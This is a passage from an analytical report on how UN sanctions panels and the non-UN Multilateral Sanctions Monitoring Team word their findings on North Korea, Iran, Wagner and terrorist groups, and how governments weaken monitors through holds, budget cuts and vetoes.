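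Later events partly test the team's forecasts. In February the team wrote that a ransom of about $50 million, which JNIM had reportedly received, would probably embolden and strengthen the group. According to BolNews' *UN Report*, the August report describes a large offensive in April, partly funded by the ransom, in which JNIM and a Tuareg-led force took the town of Kidal. A suicide car bomber also killed Mali's defence minister in Kati, a garrison town just outside Bamako. These attacks fit the forecast about the ransom, although the same team made the forecast and reported the result. The forecast about Bamako is harder to judge because the team said only that JNIM was unlikely to overrun the city "soon".

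### How four panels described the Wagner Group

The choice of words also matters in reports that mainly list violations. In *The Wagner Group and UN sanctions*, LLorca compared how four expert panels wrote about Wagner, the Russian private military company that Yevgeny Prigozhin led until his death in August 2023. LLorca had coordinated the panel on the Central African Republic, one of the four.

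The Libya panel was the most explicit. In 2021 it devoted a section and a 38-page annex to Wagner, with the group's command structure, pay slips and photographs, and it reported on combat jets under Wagner's control. A year later it published details from a tablet computer left behind south of Tripoli, which held minefield maps and a resupply list that the panel linked to the Wagner commander Dimitry Utkin. The panel concluded that the supply of fighters, training and weapons broke the arms embargo.

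The panel on the Central African Republic wrote of "Russian instructors" and never used the name Wagner. It counted 175 instructors in 2018 and 235 a year later. By 2021 there were more than the 500 the sanctions committee had approved, and they were leading combat operations. The panel documented "indiscriminate killing" and looting by these instructors.

The panel on Mali reported that "white-skinned soldiers" had arrived by helicopter in March 2022, joined Malian troops and executed 33 civilians. It named Wagner when quoting a statement by former rebels. It also reported, in a footnote, that Russian officials had confirmed to the panel in Moscow in March 2023 that Wagner contractors were in Mali. The panel on Sudan did not report on Russian private contractors, although the international press had covered Wagner's activities there since at least 2022.

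Differences between the mandates explain part of this. Libya's embargo covered weapons, training and other military help, so the panel had good reason to identify the supplier. In the Central African Republic, the committee had authorised the instructors, and the violations were having more of them than it had approved and equipment it had not cleared. The Mali sanctions included no arms embargo, so the presence of a foreign military company did not in itself violate them. The embargo on Sudan applied only to Darfur.

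The Libya panel and the panel on the Central African Republic jointly investigated a cargo plane registered as TL-KMZ but described it differently, and their mandates do not explain why. The Libya panel wrote that Wagner operated the plane, while the other panel wrote that it carried "Russian instructors and their equipment" on their rotations.

The two panels may have applied their evidentiary standards to different material. The Libya panel had Wagner's documents, while the instructors' coordinator in the Central African Republic had told the other panel that Russia's defence ministry recruited them and that no private company had hired them. LLorca does not rule out that some panels avoided naming Wagner for fear of a Russian reaction in the Council, but says one can only speculate about the reasons. The comparison covers only public reports, and the panels' confidential updates may have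 been more direct.

Calling the perpetrators "Wagner" attributes the killings to a private company, while calling them "Russian instructors" comes closer to attributing them to the Russian state. A panel that lists violations still has to decide who committed them, and that decision can be as contentious as a judgement about a threat.

### Are lists safer but less useful?

The political argument for lists is that governments find it harder to object to a ship's name and a date than to a judgement about their intentions. Monitors who stick to documented acts can say they have only recorded what happened. The drawback, on this view, is that readers have to work out what the facts mean.

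The record gives little support to the claim about safety. The DPRK Panel, which came closer to a pure list, lost its mandate, while the 1267 Monitoring Team survives. The Libya panel named Wagner and its commanders, and the sanctions on Libya remain in force. The Mali panel used cautious language, and Russia still voted down the sanctions in August 2023. These few cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that who the offender is matters more than the type of report. The DPRK Panel's evidence often led to ships and companies in China and Russia, while the 1267 Monitoring Team writes mostly about groups that no Council member defends in public. When members' interests do conflict, the team attributes each claim to an unnamed state and leaves the dispute unresolved.

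How useful a list is depends on the reader. A bank or a port authority can act on a company name or a ship's registration number, but can do little with a finding that a threat has become "multipolar". 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) described the DPRK Panel's last report as full of vital information on sanctions evasion, and expected students of sanctions to miss the panel. A ministry deciding where to send money and advisers needs an overview of the threat, which a list of attacks or shipments would not provide. The Monitoring Team's August 2026 report gave such an overview. *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), a summary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, says the report put about two-thirds of the fighters of both Islamic State and Al-Qaida in Africa and described Islamic State as being at a "lower ebb" after the killing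 of two deputy leaders.

Lists are also a poor guide to trends. If a panel documents more cyberattacks this year than last, there may have been more attacks, or the panel may have found a better source, and someone has to judge which explanation is right. The 1267 Monitoring Team reported that Islamic State's West African branch carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in 2024, and took the increase as a sign of greater operational capacity. Because the team gave the count as well as its interpretation, readers who doubted the interpretation could still use the count.

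Defenders of lists reply that outsiders can check a well-documented list. A journalist or a defence lawyer can compare the Libya panel's photographs and pay slips with other records, and a company named in a report can point to a specific mistake. Readers can't check an assessment built on undisclosed intelligence in this way. In September 2025, for instance, Al-Qaida's Yemeni branch publicly denied the team's finding that it cooperated with the Houthis. The team replied that member states had provided evidence. A terrorist group's denial is worth little, so the team is probably right, but it did not publish that evidence.

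Specialists face the same difficulty. In FDD's *UN report* (2026), Edmund Fitton-Brown, who used to coordinate the team, and the analyst Bill Roggio challenged one of the team's latest claims about Al-Qaida. Readers without access to the underlying intelligence can weigh the two men's reputations and arguments against the team's, but they cannot test the claim.

The reply is strong, but it is an argument for publishing evidence, which monitors can do with either kind of report. The DPRK Panel's figure for North Korea's foreign-currency income came from a single unnamed government, so it was hard to check even though most of the report was well documented. The 1267 Monitoring Team's thirty-seventh report included one analysis that outsiders can repeat. The team counted the countries and other key words in the main headlines of Islamic State's weekly newsletter over two periods of about six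 months. References to Mozambique increased and references to Cameroon fell sharply. The team warned that the figures showed what Islamic State wanted to promote, not necessarily what was happening on the ground.

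## How do governments weaken or stop UN monitors?

A government that dislikes a panel's findings can weaken the panel long before its mandate comes up for renewal. The mildest methods are to change the wording or length of a report while letting the panel continue its work. Harsher methods are to leave the panel without experts or money for travel. A permanent member of the Security Council can also close the panel by vetoing the renewal.

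### Evidence, length and wording

The DPRK Panel agreed on its reports by consensus, so any of its eight members could hold out against a passage. In 2020 NK Pro, a news service that covers North Korea, interviewed five former members about the pressures on their work. Former members from Russia and China declined to take part.

Many of the quarrels were over satellite images. When a cooperative government gave the panel a picture of a ship, the panel would send it to China with a request for information, and Chinese officials would dispute what it showed. According to Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, one of the five, many images do need interpretation, but the officials disputed even perfectly clear ones.

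Disagreements within the panel affected the wording of its reports. Some noted that a couple of experts thought certain information could not be further corroborated. One former member said this just meant that the information was politically sensitive, or that a minority rejected the majority's conclusion. Readers who didn't know that would read the note as a warning about the evidence.

Governments also shorten reports. Kleine-Ahlbrandt said that pressure from member states had halved the midterm report of August 2019, and NK Pro reported that China then led an effort to lower the next year's limit from 20,000 words to 8,000. Such a limit harms a list of violations more than a general assessment, because the report must give a ship, a date, an owner and some proof for each violation. It also discourages the experts, one of whom asked why anyone would bother if the committee wanted only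 an executive summary.

The panel's 2018 midterm report never came out because of a dispute between the United States and Russia. Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of pressing the panel to change its reporting, which Russia denied.

Governments other than Russia and China also put pressure on panels. One former member told NK Pro that almost every state, including South Korea, calls the panel's work unreliable when one of its own companies appears in a case. The former member also thought the panel had made itself easier to attack by relying too heavily, from about 2017, on information from unnamed states, whereas earlier members had checked what governments told them against other sources. When a finding relies on one government's word, the accused state can dismiss it as only an allegation.

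In 2022, the eight experts on the UN's North Korea sanctions panel agreed on how sanctions were affecting ordinary North Koreans but not on how to word the finding, and the advance draft of their report contained no analysis of those effects, according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions*. The wording mattered because Russia and China wanted some of the sanctions lifted, and a strong sentence about harm to civilians would have helped their case. Because the panel needed consensus, the disagreement over wording kept the whole subject out of the draft. The panel's final report, in 2024, did include a section on unintended harm.

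### An awkward fact left out in South Sudan

In early 2018 the panel on South Sudan had an arms expert but no arms embargo to monitor. Britain and the United States wanted an embargo, Russia opposed it, and the Security Council had compromised by asking the panel to gather information on arms supplies, "including through illicit trafficking networks". Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, pointed out in PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions* that the panel's account of its methods regularly failed to mention that there was no embargo. Readers therefore had to guess how the expert decided which networks were illicit.

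The omission affected the findings. In one passage the panel described a possible attempt by a company in Cairo to sell armoured vehicles to South Sudan. Two unnamed sources said the deal was really part of an embezzlement scheme. The panel still called Egypt's role in the conflict a frequent source of tension in the region, which angered the Egyptian delegation.

Carisch blames lapses of this kind almost entirely on pressure from the five permanent members, but gives no evidence that anyone told the South Sudan panel to leave the fact out. The Council's deadlock is enough to explain the omission. The Council had given the panel a task that made little sense without an embargo, and the panel could not have described its methods honestly without pointing that out to the governments responsible.

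Governments can weaken a panel's standards by endorsing poorly supported findings as well as by suppressing well-supported ones. Carisch's other example, which involves Western governments, is the panel on Yemen. The panel wrote that it had no evidence of who had supplied the Houthis' ballistic missiles, then found Iran "non-compliant" for failing to prevent the supply. Eleven of the fifteen Security Council members backed a British draft resolution that repeated the finding, but Russia vetoed it.

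### Holding up appointments

One member of a sanctions committee can keep a panel empty, because the committee must agree on every expert. Aaron Arnold, the DPRK Panel's finance expert from 2019 to 2021, writes in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that in 2021 Russia held up appointments to the panels on South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali. He thinks Russia wanted to hide the activities of its mercenaries.

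Two years later Russia did the same to the panel on the Central African Republic. In May 2023 the panel had reported that the country's army was using two aircraft without an exemption from the arms embargo, one of which had belonged to a Russian company. According to ORF, an Indian research institute, Russia put a six-month hold on new appointments that August, saying the panel lacked independence and neutrality. It lifted the hold in December. The new experts then had until July 2024 to finish their report, which gave them about four months less than the year they should have had.

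A hold is also politically easier for a government than a veto, because it happens in a closed committee. A government casts a veto in a public vote and then has to defend it in a General Assembly debate.

### Cutting the money

Arnold says Russia, working with China, used its influence to slash the DPRK Panel's budget and impose pointless administrative restrictions on travel. Since then, a UN-wide cash shortage has made such restrictions easier to justify.

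In a February 2025 letter to all member states, Secretary-General António Guterres announced plans to cut spending by about $400 million (United Nations, 2025). Governments had left $760 million of their regular contributions unpaid, which had largely emptied the UN's reserve. Guterres restricted hiring and said that "official travel and the hiring of consultants and experts will be minimized". The restrictions covered the whole regular budget, but they affect sanctions panels more directly than offices of permanent staff, because panels consist of consultants who need to travel.

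The shortage comes largely from two permanent members of the Council. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2025) put US arrears to the regular budget at $1.5 billion and China's unpaid contributions for that year at $587 million. For 2020, the United Nations proposed $57.5 million for all the sanctions teams, groups and panels together. The US arrears would have covered that budget for about 26 years.

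The UN Secretariat tried to protect its direct support for the Security Council from cuts, and in 2025 Council members considered the effects on their daily work marginal. But Security Council Report expected further cuts to mean fewer reports. It also described the Council's habit of asking the Secretariat for new work "within existing resources", which lets members request tasks without funding them.

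The pressure had not eased by June 2026, when *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) described shrinking resources and continuing budget cuts across the UN's counter-terrorism bodies. The paper also criticised the growing dependence on voluntary contributions, which lets donors steer the work. The 1267 Monitoring Team's trust fund carries the same risk, although it may protect the team from late payments to the regular budget.

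Deliberate pressure is hard to tell from ordinary cost-cutting. A government that questions the cost of a research trip may want to save money or to stop the research, and the panel loses the trip either way.

### How the DPRK Panel ended

The Council had supported the DPRK Panel unanimously for 14 years when the panel's mandate came up for renewal in March 2024. The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, proposed extending it by a year, to 30 April 2025. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), members postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more time for negotiations, but these did not produce a new text. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia ended the panel by vetoing the resolution.

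Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, gave two main reasons. He said that the sanctions did not work and that the West was using them to strangle North Korea. He also said the panel was biased. ORF quotes him as saying it was "playing into the hands of Western approaches" and analysing "newspaper headlines and poor-quality photos".

The first reason is an argument about the sanctions, but closing the panel did not end them. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* notes that after the panel's mandate ended on 30 April, the sanctions committee continued to operate and states still had to apply the sanctions. Arnold points out that the panel's reports were never meant to assess whether the sanctions were effective.

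The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto "nothing more than an attempt to silence independent, objective investigations" and accused Russia of violating the sanctions (Japan's Mission to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). They did not answer the complaint about evidence. Arnold answered it by noting that the panel's Russian and Chinese members had also agreed to the reports. Their agreement makes it hard to call the reports biased Western products, but it doesn't prove that every finding was sound, because experts who have to reach a consensus may accept a weak claim in exchange for something else.

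Angad Singh Brar, an analyst at ORF, takes Russia's complaint more seriously. The panel's last report described two ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*, that had carried hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia. Western governments treated this as evidence of arms shipments, but the panel had not published direct proof of what was in the containers. Brar concluded that panels on such contested subjects should leave nothing to conjecture, because a hostile government can use any gap against them.

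Better evidence would probably not have saved the panel. Former members were already complaining in 2020 that it relied on unnamed governments, but Russia kept voting to renew it. By 2024 the panel was investigating Russia's own purchases of North Korean weapons. The timing suggests that Russia acted to protect itself, and stronger proof about the containers would only have given it more reason to do so.

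Arnold expected the loss of trust to matter as much as the loss of information. Almost all countries had trusted the panel's reports. Western governments and research institutes could publish their own findings, but many countries would suspect them of serving Western intelligence. Eleven governments later formed the MSMT to continue the work outside the UN.

Russia had used its veto to end monitoring before. In 2017 it stopped an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2023 it ended both the sanctions on Mali and the panel that monitored them.

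### The Iran panel that never had a member

The Council set up a committee on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006 and later gave it an expert panel. Both lapsed after the 2015 nuclear deal, when resolution 2231 suspended the sanctions. Under the resolution's snapback mechanism, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was in serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

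France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Russia had already proposed extending the deal for six months and revised the text with China, but several European countries and the United States opposed the extension (Security Council Report, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September, and most Council members believe the committee and the panel's mandate returned with them. Russia and China hold that the three governments had no right to trigger the mechanism and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

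The panel formally existed for a year but never had any experts. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight, and according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), China and Russia rejected all of them. The committee had no chair because the Council had not agreed on who would lead its committees that year.

Governments have even blocked the committee's reports on its own inactivity. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says that Colombia, which held the Council presidency in June, circulated a draft report covering the previous nine months. According to the draft, the committee had held no meetings and had objected to none of the 13 requests it received for exemptions from the asset freeze. China and Russia blocked the draft, as they had blocked an American one in March. The Council still discussed Iran in March, because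 eleven members voted for the agenda and the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

The United States then drafted a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year, and the Council voted on it on 17 September. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Nebenzya said the resolution had no legal basis. France replied that the Secretary-General had acknowledged that the resolution which created the panel was back in force, and that the Council was therefore obliged to address the panel's renewal (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

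Russia and China argued that this panel had no right to exist. They did not need to accuse it of bias, since it had never written anything. The US representative, Jennifer Locetta, suspected a different motive and said that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Locetta called the vetoes part of a wider effort, citing delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic.

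Two weeks later the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. Because the United States was in an armed conflict with Iran at the time, outsiders had good reason to want independent confirmation, but no UN panel existed to provide it. Waltz promised in the same speech to work towards an independent panel of several countries, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

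Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accepted in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the UN panel "will no longer operate", but said the sanctions still bound every member state.

### An illustration of how renewal periods affect survival

Suppose that each time a monitoring body's mandate comes up for renewal, there is a 5% chance that a permanent member vetoes it. This figure is invented for illustration and is not an estimate for any real panel. The body then has a 95% chance of surviving each renewal, and a 0.95^*n* chance of surviving *n* renewals.

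If a body has a 95% chance of surviving each renewal vote, one that needs renewal every year has about a 46% chance (0.95^15) of surviving all 15 votes in 15 years, counting the one at the end of the last year. A body with three-year terms faces only five votes in that time, so its chance is about 77% (0.95^5).

The calculation assumes that votes are independent, that only a veto can end the mandate, that the chance of a veto never changes, and that this chance is the same for long and short terms. The last assumption is doubtful because a government might be more willing to veto a panel that it would otherwise have to tolerate for three years. If the chance of a veto rose to about 14% at each three-year renewal, the body with three-year terms would do no better than the one with yearly terms.

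The least realistic assumption is that each renewal vote is independent of the others. Vetoes depend on relations between governments, which can stay good or bad for years. The DPRK Panel won every renewal until Russia had a strong reason to end it, and after that another attempt would probably have failed too. Longer terms might not have helped, since a panel renewed every three years from 2009 would still have come up for renewal in 2024, the year of the veto. Rivalries between governments also affect several panels at once, so a government that has just closed one is more likely to close the next.

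Survival is also an incomplete measure of how well a panel is doing. Arnold recalls that Russia and China sometimes threatened to block the DPRK Panel's renewal unless the committee agreed to changes in its mandate. Most of the changes were small, but together they reduced the panel's autonomy. In the illustration, each of those years would count as a success. Because renewal is yearly, governments can bargain for changes each year, even if they never use the veto.

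If a panel's mandate continued until the Council ended it, the veto would protect the panel instead of threatening it. A hostile government would need a new resolution to close the panel, and any permanent member that supported the panel could veto that resolution. The sanctions on North Korea have outlasted the panel that monitored them because they have no end date. The Iran committee has no end date either, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, but the panel that was supposed to serve it had a fixed term.

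Permanent members have a reason to refuse such a mandate, because they would give up the power to end it alone. Governments with no wish to protect the panel's targets may also want a regular chance to close a panel that does poor work.

An open-ended mandate would also not prevent milder forms of pressure. The Iran committee went a year without meeting, and a panel with no end date could be just as idle if the committee refused to approve its experts. A government could empty the panel by blocking successors as experts reached the five-year limit. To prevent that, the Council would have to let serving experts stay until the committee agreed on replacements.

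## Can a group of willing states do the monitoring instead?

Eleven governments launched the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 without seeking Security Council approval, so Russia could not veto it. The members are the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They have since published three reports on the sanctions against North Korea, which makes the MSMT the best available test of monitoring without a UN mandate.

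### Who runs the MSMT

The members issued a short statement on 16 October 2024 that is the closest thing the team has to a mandate. Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) published it as *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024). The members' stated goal is to help states apply the sanctions fully by "publishing information based on rigorous inquiry" into violations and evasion. They set no reporting schedule or evidentiary standard, and the team reports to no committee. They also set no end date, so no government can end the team by blocking a renewal.

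A steering committee of the eleven governments first met in Washington on 19 February 2025. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025), the team would also publicise successful enforcement. Neither statement gives staff numbers, a budget or voting rules, so outsiders can't tell whether one member can block a finding. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* refers to the member states' "delegates", whereas the DPRK Panel's experts were supposed to refuse instructions from their governments. The MSMT's member governments supply much of the information and publish the result in their own name.

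The members also choose the topics. Unlike the DPRK Panel, the MSMT covers one subject at a time. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), came out in May 2025. The team said it chose this subject because it was one of the most pressing violations, and promised to cover others later. A report on cyber theft and remote IT workers followed in October 2025, and one on overseas labour in September 2026. This is about the same pace as the panel, which produced 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. But a subject isn't covered until the members choose it, and the harm that sanctions do to civilians falls outside the team's stated purpose.

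### Where the information comes from

Most findings in the May 2025 report begin with "According to an MSMT participating state". The report does not name the state, so readers know only that each claim came from one of eleven governments.

For example, the MSMT printed two different estimates of the artillery ammunition shipped from North Korea, without trying to reconcile them. One member state told the team that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds between January and mid-December 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a period almost twice as long, from August 2023 to March 2025. Its count covered fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap.

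The strongest evidence in that report came from outside the member governments. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined missile remains in Ukraine and identified them as North Korean by the bolt pattern around the igniter, the steering parts and Korean lettering. One part carried the number 113, which may stand for the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar. Other specialists can check these details against the published photographs.

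The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, published on 16 September 2026, draws on information from member governments, open sources, and testimonies from North Korean workers provided by the human rights group Global Rights Compliance. The MSMT acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but says the material corroborates its understanding of the labour programme, "lending high confidence to the assertions herein".

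That is a weak reason for high confidence, because press reports that match what governments already believe may have helped to form the belief, or may come from the same officials. The phrase also covers every assertion at once, from the presence of North Koreans in a Russian drone factory to the number of workers worldwide. Giving each finding its own confidence level, as the Sudan panel did, would have been much more informative.

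### Notice to 35 governments

Before publishing the labour report, the team warned nearly all the countries it identified, 35 in total, and gave them a chance to respond. It included replies that offered "new, substantive information" or described action the government had taken. It also promised to highlight the efforts of countries that provide evidence of investigations or repatriations.

Laos used this process. Its government answered an MSMT inquiry in July 2026 about people and companies in the October 2025 report, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). The government confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, said that all had left by 2025, and denied that several of the companies existed.

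The procedure has two weaknesses. The MSMT says it gives governments advance notice, but doesn't mention notifying the companies and brokers it names, although the UN's 2006 standards call for a right of reply for anyone a panel names as a violator. The team also includes only the replies it considers substantive, so readers can't tell whether a government sent a bare denial or never answered.

### How many workers are there?

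The MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean labourers are working in at least 17 countries. It gives separate ranges for China and Russia, and subtracting these from the total gives the range for everywhere else.

| Location | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20,000 | 70,000 | 3.5 |
| Russia | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2.0 |
| At least 15 other countries | 600 | 1,280 | 2.1 |
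| Total | 35,600 | 101,280 | 2.8 |

The two totals are the sum of the low figures and the sum of the high figures. They look precise to the nearest ten only because they combine small counts from Africa and Asia with a Chinese estimate rounded to the nearest ten thousand. Uncertainty about China accounts for 50,000 of the 65,680 between the totals, so better counts elsewhere could narrow the range by at most 15,680.

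The estimate is good enough for the legal finding. In 2017 the Security Council ordered states to send home almost all North Koreans earning income abroad by the end of 2019, and even 20,000 workers in China would be a large breach. The estimate also supports the claim that nearly all the workers are in China and Russia. Even with the lowest figures for those two countries and the highest for all others, the others would have less than 4% of the total.

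The MSMT's statement that most of the workers are in China is less well supported. If China had 20,000 and Russia 30,000, both within the published ranges, most would be in Russia. The team may have good reasons to think this unlikely.

The range is also too wide to show whether the sanctions have reduced the number of workers. In December 2019 the American-funded broadcaster RFA cited a South Korean government estimate of 70,000 to 100,000 workers abroad at the end of 2017. That estimate falls within the new range, so the total may have halved or stayed the same. In August 2019 a South Korean trade association put the number in China alone at 70,000 to 80,000. The MSMT's upper limit for China is 70,000, which suggests a fall there if both estimates counted the same kinds of worker.

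Recent changes are too small to detect in this way. The MSMT reports that 10,000 to 20,000 workers left China between 2023 and 2025 and that about 10,000 arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Daily NK, a news service that relies on anonymous sources, reported that another 20,000 were due by early September 2026. If the true number in China rose from 30,000 to 50,000, the published range could stay the same.

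Visa records are a better guide to the trend. The labour report counts 36,413 Russian visas for North Koreans in 2025, about four times as many as the year before, according to 조's *북한 해외 노동 고용 최대 10만1천 명, 책임 물어야*, an article from Voice of America's Korean service. Student visas made up 35,839 of the total, more than the MSMT's upper estimate for workers in Russia. Russia has officially issued no work visas to North Koreans since 2020. Some visa holders may have left, never travelled or really been students, so visas can't replace a headcount. But a fourfold rise in one year is hard to explain without a large increase in arrivals.

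The number of workers is also a poor guide to how much North Korea earns, which the MSMT puts at $450 million to $800 million for 2025. At the team's average wage of $7,500 a year, the workers in Russia would have earned $112.5 million to $225 million. Most of North Korea's total came from IT workers, according to Voice of America's account of the report. Sending home thousands of builders or textile workers might therefore barely affect the funding of the weapons programmes.

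News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (Lee, 2026) gave both ends of the range. The Korea Times' *Up to 100,000 NK workers sent abroad* (2026) opened with "around 100,000 workers" and gave the full range further down, while the Voice of America article opened with more than 100,000, although the midpoint of the range is about 68,000. In March 2024, the DPRK Panel had already reported more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The MSMT repeated this in May 2025, and Global Rights Compliance's *New report reveals testimonies of North Koreans exploited across Russia* did so in March 2026, which can look like independent confirmation.

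### A list with some judgements added

The five-question test gives similar results for the MSMT's reports on arms and labour.

| Question | Arms, May 2025 | Labour, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | Yes, including six aircraft by tail number and four ships | Yes, including host countries and organisations that place workers |
| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | Seldom; mostly single figures from one state | Yes, with ranges and one general statement of confidence |
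| Does it judge capability or intent? | Both, including better missile guidance and plans for closer cooperation | Mainly intent, such as Russia's use of student visas to disguise workers |
| Does it look ahead? | Briefly | Briefly; it expects the number in China to grow |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | No, though it applies the legal cap on petroleum | No, though it applies the legal ban on workers |

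Both MSMT reports mainly list violations, as the DPRK Panel's did. Moving the monitoring outside the UN affected the reports' format less than how openly they accuse a permanent member of the Security Council. In May 2025, the MSMT wrote that Russia and North Korea were committing "flagrant violations", a phrase the panel's Russian expert could have blocked.

### The argument over leaving the UN

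Soon after the veto, Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, argued for monitoring from outside. He had coordinated the DPRK Panel from May 2021 to April 2023 and, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*, lost the post in a dispute between the Western permanent members and Russia and China. He therefore knows the panel's work first-hand, but he may also hold a grievance over losing the post.

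In 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime*, Penton-Voak argued that the panel's consensus rule let its Russian and Chinese experts keep whole investigations out of its reports. Governments then became less willing to share intelligence, because the panel couldn't publish the best of it. He also thought that moving the monitoring outside the UN would lose little enforcement. The sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's implementation recommendations since 2017, while banks and insurers had been using the names in its reports.

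The MSMT differs somewhat from the body Penton-Voak proposed. He wanted professional investigators of any nationality, bound by contract to be independent and expected to stay out of cases involving their own countries. He suggested housing them in an international organisation and having them report about every three months, with extra reports on incidents. He also wanted them to corroborate intelligence themselves and to have lawyers, since companies could sue a body without UN status. The MSMT has kept the right of reply for governments, but it reports less often than he suggested, and much of its evidence is a member state's own assertion. His argument against the UN is therefore stronger than the argument for replacing it with the MSMT.

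The 2025 analysis of the team in 38 North identified a drawback of excluding Russia and China. Their experts had been obstructive, but a finding that held up against their objections was more convincing. No MSMT member has a similar motive to challenge a claim about North Korea or Russia. A Russian expert would surely have asked why one government's count of artillery rounds was so much higher than an independent estimate.

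38 North also expected members to go easy on China to protect their trade, and perhaps on Russia to protect ceasefire talks over Ukraine. The team has not gone easy on Russia, but the evidence on China is less clear. The labour report places most of the workers in China but devotes about 12 pages to China and 24 to Russia, and none of the three reports has focused mainly on China. The team may simply have better sources on Russia.

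The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) warned that other countries may disregard findings that lack UN backing, and that Western sanctions based on those findings could increase resentment of the West. It recommended a broad coalition with developing countries, whose territory sanctions evaders often use, and a way for outside governments to contribute data and suggestions. Eighteen months later, the MSMT still had the same eleven members, all wealthy democracies with close ties to Washington.

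North Korea's reaction is weak evidence about this problem. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), its foreign ministry called the MSMT a "plot-breeding organization" five days after the labour report came out and denied that any third party could investigate its relations with other countries. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reported that the ministry also dismissed the team as a creature of the United States. The ministry rejected the UN's own resolutions too, so it would probably have objected to the same findings from a UN panel.

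Governments outside the dispute are a better test. The 38 North analysis predicted that they would probably ignore the team's requests, because these are not binding and a reply might look like taking the West's side. But Laos replied, and by July 2026 the MSMT had credited it and three other governments with meaningful steps after its October report. Penton-Voak could not recall a single helpful answer from a state involved in evasion during his time on the UN panel. Four governments are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a neutral state may cooperate with a team that has no UN mandate.

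The MSMT also still relies on the UN for its standards, since it measures conduct against Security Council resolutions that Russia and China themselves voted for. A coalition of governments watching frontier AI would have no such rules to cite.

In the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, issued with the labour report, the MSMT's own members urged the Security Council to restore the UN panel "in the same strength and structure". That would bring back the Russian and Chinese experts and the consensus rule, which Penton-Voak blamed for the panel's failures. The members give up little by asking while Russia can veto the request. If Russia ever agreed, they would have to decide whether to keep publishing their own reports alongside those of a panel that could again leave out whatever Russia disliked.

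## How do inspectors with access to sites word their findings?

The MSMT and the UN's expert panels take much of what they publish from governments. Some international inspectors also have a right to enter sites, under a treaty or a Security Council resolution, and can weigh, sample and photograph things themselves. Those who inspected nuclear material, chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq's banned weapons all wrote most firmly about what they had measured. They wrote less firmly when the evidence came from documents or foreign intelligence, and they usually left governments to decide whether a finding was a breach.

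### From a declaration to a safeguards conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and several proposals for an AI agency are modeled on it. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Each state then declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it.

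Inspectors weigh and sample this material, count items and check the operator's records. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and swabs can detect uranium particles that do not match the declared work. The agency sets targets for how often to repeat the checks.

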